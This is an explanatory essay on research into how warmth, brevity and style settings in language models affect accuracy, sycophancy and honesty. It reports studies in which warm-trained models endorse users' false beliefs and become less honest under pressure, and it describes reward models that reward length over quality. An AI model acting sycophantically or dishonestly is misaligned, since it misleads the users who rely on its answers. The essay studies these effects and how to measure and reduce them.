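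"Warm" covers several changes at once. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions GPT-4o received for rewriting the replies. It had to preserve every fact, add little length, write informally as if to a trusted friend, and validate the user's feelings. A model could easily learn to endorse users' beliefs from examples that only validate their feelings. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes caused the errors.

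The researchers ran four further tests to rule out other explanations:

- **General ability.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. Adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
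- **Cold replies.** The researchers trained the three largest models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
- **Prompting.** Asking for warmth in the prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. With false beliefs attached, though, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama-3.1-70B.

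The cold replies are the most important control, because they show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to damage a large model. But their direct style might improve accuracy and hide some damage caused by the fine-tuning. To measure that damage separately, someone would have to train a model on the original replies.

### A control with the original replies

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) reports that experiment, which used a larger set of 15,870 shared conversations and three small models. One version of the training data kept the original replies, one made every reply warm, and an "adaptive" version varied the tone with the subject. The table gives the average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, calculated from the published scores.

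| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Training on the original replies lowered test scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on warm ones lowered them by 5.9, so warmth explains little or none of the loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions.

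The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly from being trained to be warm. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gave the models more opportunity to drift. Their control may also have been at a disadvantage, if the original ChatGPT replies were worse than the rewritten versions. Training one large model on original, cold and warm replies would largely settle the question.

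The new study provides less evidence about sycophancy. Its test makes the model choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and before any training the models chose the independent answer only 3.7 to 6.4% of the time. Because that rate was already so low, the test could hardly detect an increase in sycophancy. The study also has no direct counterpart to the earlier study's factual questions with false beliefs attached, which showed one of that study's largest gaps.

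In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on 4,803 examples that covered the same subjects as the tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers. One was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was looking for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Llama's accuracy on the three factual tests did not change after warm training, but its score for empathy in answers to mental-health questions rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 after warm training on the shared conversations. The side effects may have been smaller partly because the model's tone changed less.

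Uniform warmth lowered the models' scores on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The table shows the percentage of honest answers.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models were less honest after uniformly warm training than after training with a varied tone. This is some evidence that tone matters even when the training questions are the same, but it isn't conclusive. The test has only 125 questions, and GPT-4o wrote the two sets of answers separately, so they may differ in content as well as tone. In the experiment with shared conversations, uniformly warm training again gave lower honesty scores than training with a varied tone, but higher scores than training on the original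 replies.

Prompts for warmth had mixed effects on accuracy. As Shi and colleagues made the prompt warmer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. The warmth prompt from the earlier study raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same test from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged the model to work step by step. But it halved the model's accuracy in medical reasoning. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones kept GPT-4o-mini within 1.1 points of its original mathematics score, so at least some of the loss of accuracy comes from applying one tone to everything.

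### Warmth and sycophancy in the activations

The link between warmth and agreement also appears in experiments with steering vectors. In the tests by Ogasawara and colleagues described earlier, a vector that reduced sycophancy also more than halved the share of warm answers.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for why training a model to be warmer makes it more willing to comply with unsafe requests. If the model's directions for warmth and compliance overlap, pushing it toward warmth also pushes it somewhat toward compliance, as with any two overlapping steering vectors.

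The measurements only partly support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the cosine between the two directions was high in Llama-3.1-8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models, so overlap can't explain much in those models. Ordinary warmth training also lowered the cosine in all four models tested. The paper's own method, which trains on the persona of a less agreeable assistant, made the models safer while still increasing their measured warmth. Whatever the mechanism, this result shows that a model can become warmer without becoming more compliant.

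Some of the overlap may come from how people judge these traits. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating sycophancy in conversations where no answer is objectively right. Ratings of sycophancy were linked to ratings of empathy. One component of sycophancy, Excitement, was associated with favourable impressions of the assistant, while another, Obsequiousness, was not. If raters reward Excitement as friendliness, training on their ratings could unintentionally increase sycophancy.

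### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and computed vectors for traits including sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts. The calculation is the same as for other steering vectors, but a developer only has to describe the trait in ordinary language. A language model then writes the contrasting instructions and test questions.

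Developers can use the vector to monitor a model as well as to steer it. If $v$ is the vector and $h$ the current activation, the projection

$$\frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

measures how far the activation points toward the trait. A developer who is training a model to be warmer could track this number for sycophancy and investigate if it rises. The number is only as good as the vector, though. If the sycophantic examples were also warmer than the others, a harmless rise in warmth would set off the same alarm.

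Subtracting the vector during generation suppresses the trait. Lambert notes that this could repair unwanted character changes from fine-tuning. He also describes later work that extracts ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions in psychology, and combines them by adding and subtracting.

Chen and colleagues found that suppressing a trait with strong steering during generation lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. General ability fell less when they instead added the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

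Anthropic found similar limits in 2024 when it steered individual features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate changes left general ability largely intact, but larger ones damaged it. Some features also had effects that their labels didn't suggest. For instance, a feature related to awareness of gender bias also changed the model's scores for age bias. A label describes the texts on which a feature is active, which doesn't fully determine what happens when someone turns the feature up.

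### Short answers and factual errors

Some questions need a correction, and a short answer may leave it out. Brevity may therefore be no safer than warmth, even though leaving words out doesn't add false ones. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading models on 876 questions with a false premise, most of them taken from satirical news. One example asks which country plans to send elite units to France if a certain party wins an election. Half the prompts asked for a short answer and half didn't mention length.

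Asking for a short answer made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false premise, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o, Mistral Large and all three Claude models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six that showed no clear effect.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the result to the length of a good rebuttal. A model has to point out the false premise and then correct it, which takes more words than accepting it. That may well be part of the reason, but a short correction is usually possible, such as the seven-word "No country has announced such a plan." The models could presumably have written that, so the cause looks more like a habit of treating brief questions as having brief answers than an impossible request.

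It is unclear whether the problem persists in newer models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were not significantly more factual than models from 18 months earlier, but it gives no separate results for short answers.

When the model can choose what to include, short answers tend to be more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, then checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and Google results. The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. In a second task, which asked for descriptions of things such as viruses, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

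These percentages understate the difference for someone reading the whole text. If the longer biography, at five times the length, makes five times as many statements, it contains about 4.8 times as many correct statements and 8.6 times as many wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause. To test whether an early mistake leads to later ones, they inserted an error, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). The better explanation was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and falls back on less certain ones as the text gets longer.

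The choice of measure can reverse the result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and detailed answers to 50 questions, based on supplied documents. Concise answers scored 0.179 higher for faithfulness to the documents, but detailed answers did better once the comparison accounted for how much each answer addressed.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from brevity. Limiting answers to between 10 and 50 words, depending on the task, raised the accuracy of four larger models by 26.3 percentage points. But the test used only the 115 of 1,485 problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. Scores on problems selected this way will tend to improve after almost any change to the prompt, because they have more room to rise than to fall. Even if the whole gain were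 real and brevity had no effect on the other problems, accuracy on the full set would rise by only about two points.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that Anthropic added to its coding assistant on April 16, 2026. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between the assistant's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a wider set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The drop was small, and other changes to the prompt may have contributed to it. Still, it affected two of the strongest models of their time, and Anthropic's usual tests had not detected it.

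One likely reason is that a coding assistant does some of its reasoning in the text it shows the user, so a word limit can cut into the reasoning as well as the presentation. Writing a biography involves little reasoning, so a limit does less harm there.

### Rewards that favour long answers

Developers often have to ask for brevity because training has made their models wordy. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with reward models in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. When they rewarded length alone instead of using the reward model, they got most of the same improvement over the starting models.

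They traced the problem mainly to the reward model. Because people often prefer the longer of two answers, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. It then rewards length even when the extra words add nothing.

ODIN, a method published in 2024, tries to separate the two. Its reward model produces two scores for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and their sum has to predict which answers people prefer:

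$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y)$$

Training makes $r_L$ follow length as closely as possible and removes the correlation between $r_Q$ and length. ODIN then discards $r_L$ and uses only $r_Q$ for reinforcement learning. Suppose a long answer scores 2 for quality and 3 for length, while a short one scores 3 for quality and 1 for length. The long answer gets the higher ordinary reward, 5 to 4, but the short one gets the higher reward under ODIN, 3 to 2.

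If thorough answers are both better and longer, a score with no correlation to length will undervalue them. Style control in general has this problem, because the data don't show how much of a preference is for length and how much is for the additional content.

Length bias also affects accuracy, in both directions. Rewarding longer answers should push a model toward facts it knows less well, based on the results of Zhao and colleagues. But it should also give the model more room to correct a user's mistake, based on the results from *Phare*.

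### Style settings in commercial chatbots

Major chatbots now let users save their style preferences. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each of which can be set to more, default or less. OpenAI introduced them on December 19, 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can also choose an overall personality: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical.

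Google's Gemini app can change the length, language and tone of an answer after writing it (Google, *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*). In September 2026, Google extended saved instructions about style, tone and formatting from Google Docs to Gmail, Drive and other programs, according to its *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026).

Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that Claude's ready-made Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles will be removed, and that styles users wrote themselves will become "skills", which users can switch on and off. The company's coding assistant still has a built-in Concise style, listed in *Output styles*.

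OpenAI presents its settings as purely stylistic. It promises "the same capabilities" on its page about characteristics, and says on its page about personalities that they change neither what ChatGPT can do nor its safety rules. The setting for less warmth is meant to keep the answer's length and completeness the same. OpenAI's advice to developers separates style from behaviour less strictly, since *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends defining a personality partly because it helps control "decision-making style".

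OpenAI's own examples show how hard it is to change only the tone. Two of them, one warmer than the other, answer a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. Both are 26 words long, but the less warm answer recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one mentions neither and recommends practising out loud and showing curiosity about the team.

The personalities' answers can also differ in substance. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the Efficient personality answers "Possible but limited", while the Candid one begins with "Short answer: not really". These are only illustrations, and two answers from the same personality might differ just as much. Testing whether the settings affect substance would require asking the same factual questions many times under each one. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings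 let you pick the vibe*, a journalist tried the settings for a weekend and found that they change the tone immediately, but did not test accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model more sycophantic.

### From style to behaviour in general

Controlling a model's values could present a similar problem. If a developer can't make a model warmer without making it less accurate, trying to make it more cautious or follow its instructions more closely might also change things that nobody thought to measure. Alternatively, style could be a special case. Formality and reading difficulty are bound to affect each other because both depend on word choice and sentence length, but honesty and caution, for example, may not be linked in this way.

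Style can serve as a warning only if models that control it cleanly are also better at keeping their other behaviour unchanged. The results from *Phare* allow a rough check of a related idea, that models sensitive to one kind of wording are sensitive to others. Of the 17 models, 11 did worse when asked for short answers, and 10 were significantly less likely to reject a false claim when the user sounded confident about it. Six models had both weaknesses, compared with about 6.5 expected if the two were unrelated.

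All three Claude models were sensitive to brevity but not to the user's confidence, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the reverse pattern. This check is crude because it covers only 17 models and sorts them by statistical significance rather than effect size. But it doesn't support using one measure of side effects in place of the others.

A better test would take the Llama-3.1-8B model that Chang and colleagues trained to change reading difficulty and formality with less error, and then train it to be warm. If it lost less accuracy than a model without the earlier style training, it would have learned something general about making only the requested change. If it lost just as much, the skill would be specific to the features it was trained on.

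If style is a special case, changing one feature should affect only other features that share its words and sentences. Brevity fits this view fairly well, because a word limit restricts what an answer can include. Warmth is harder to fit, because warm wording doesn't force a model to get medical questions wrong. A doctor can name the right drug as easily in a warm sentence as in a cold one. If warmth still reduces accuracy in large models after a comparison with the original replies, style is less separate from substance than this view requires.

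One could object that the warm training replies changed more than style, because they also taught the model to validate the user. Researchers could test this by removing the line about validating feelings from the rewriting instructions, training the same models again and checking whether the errors remain.
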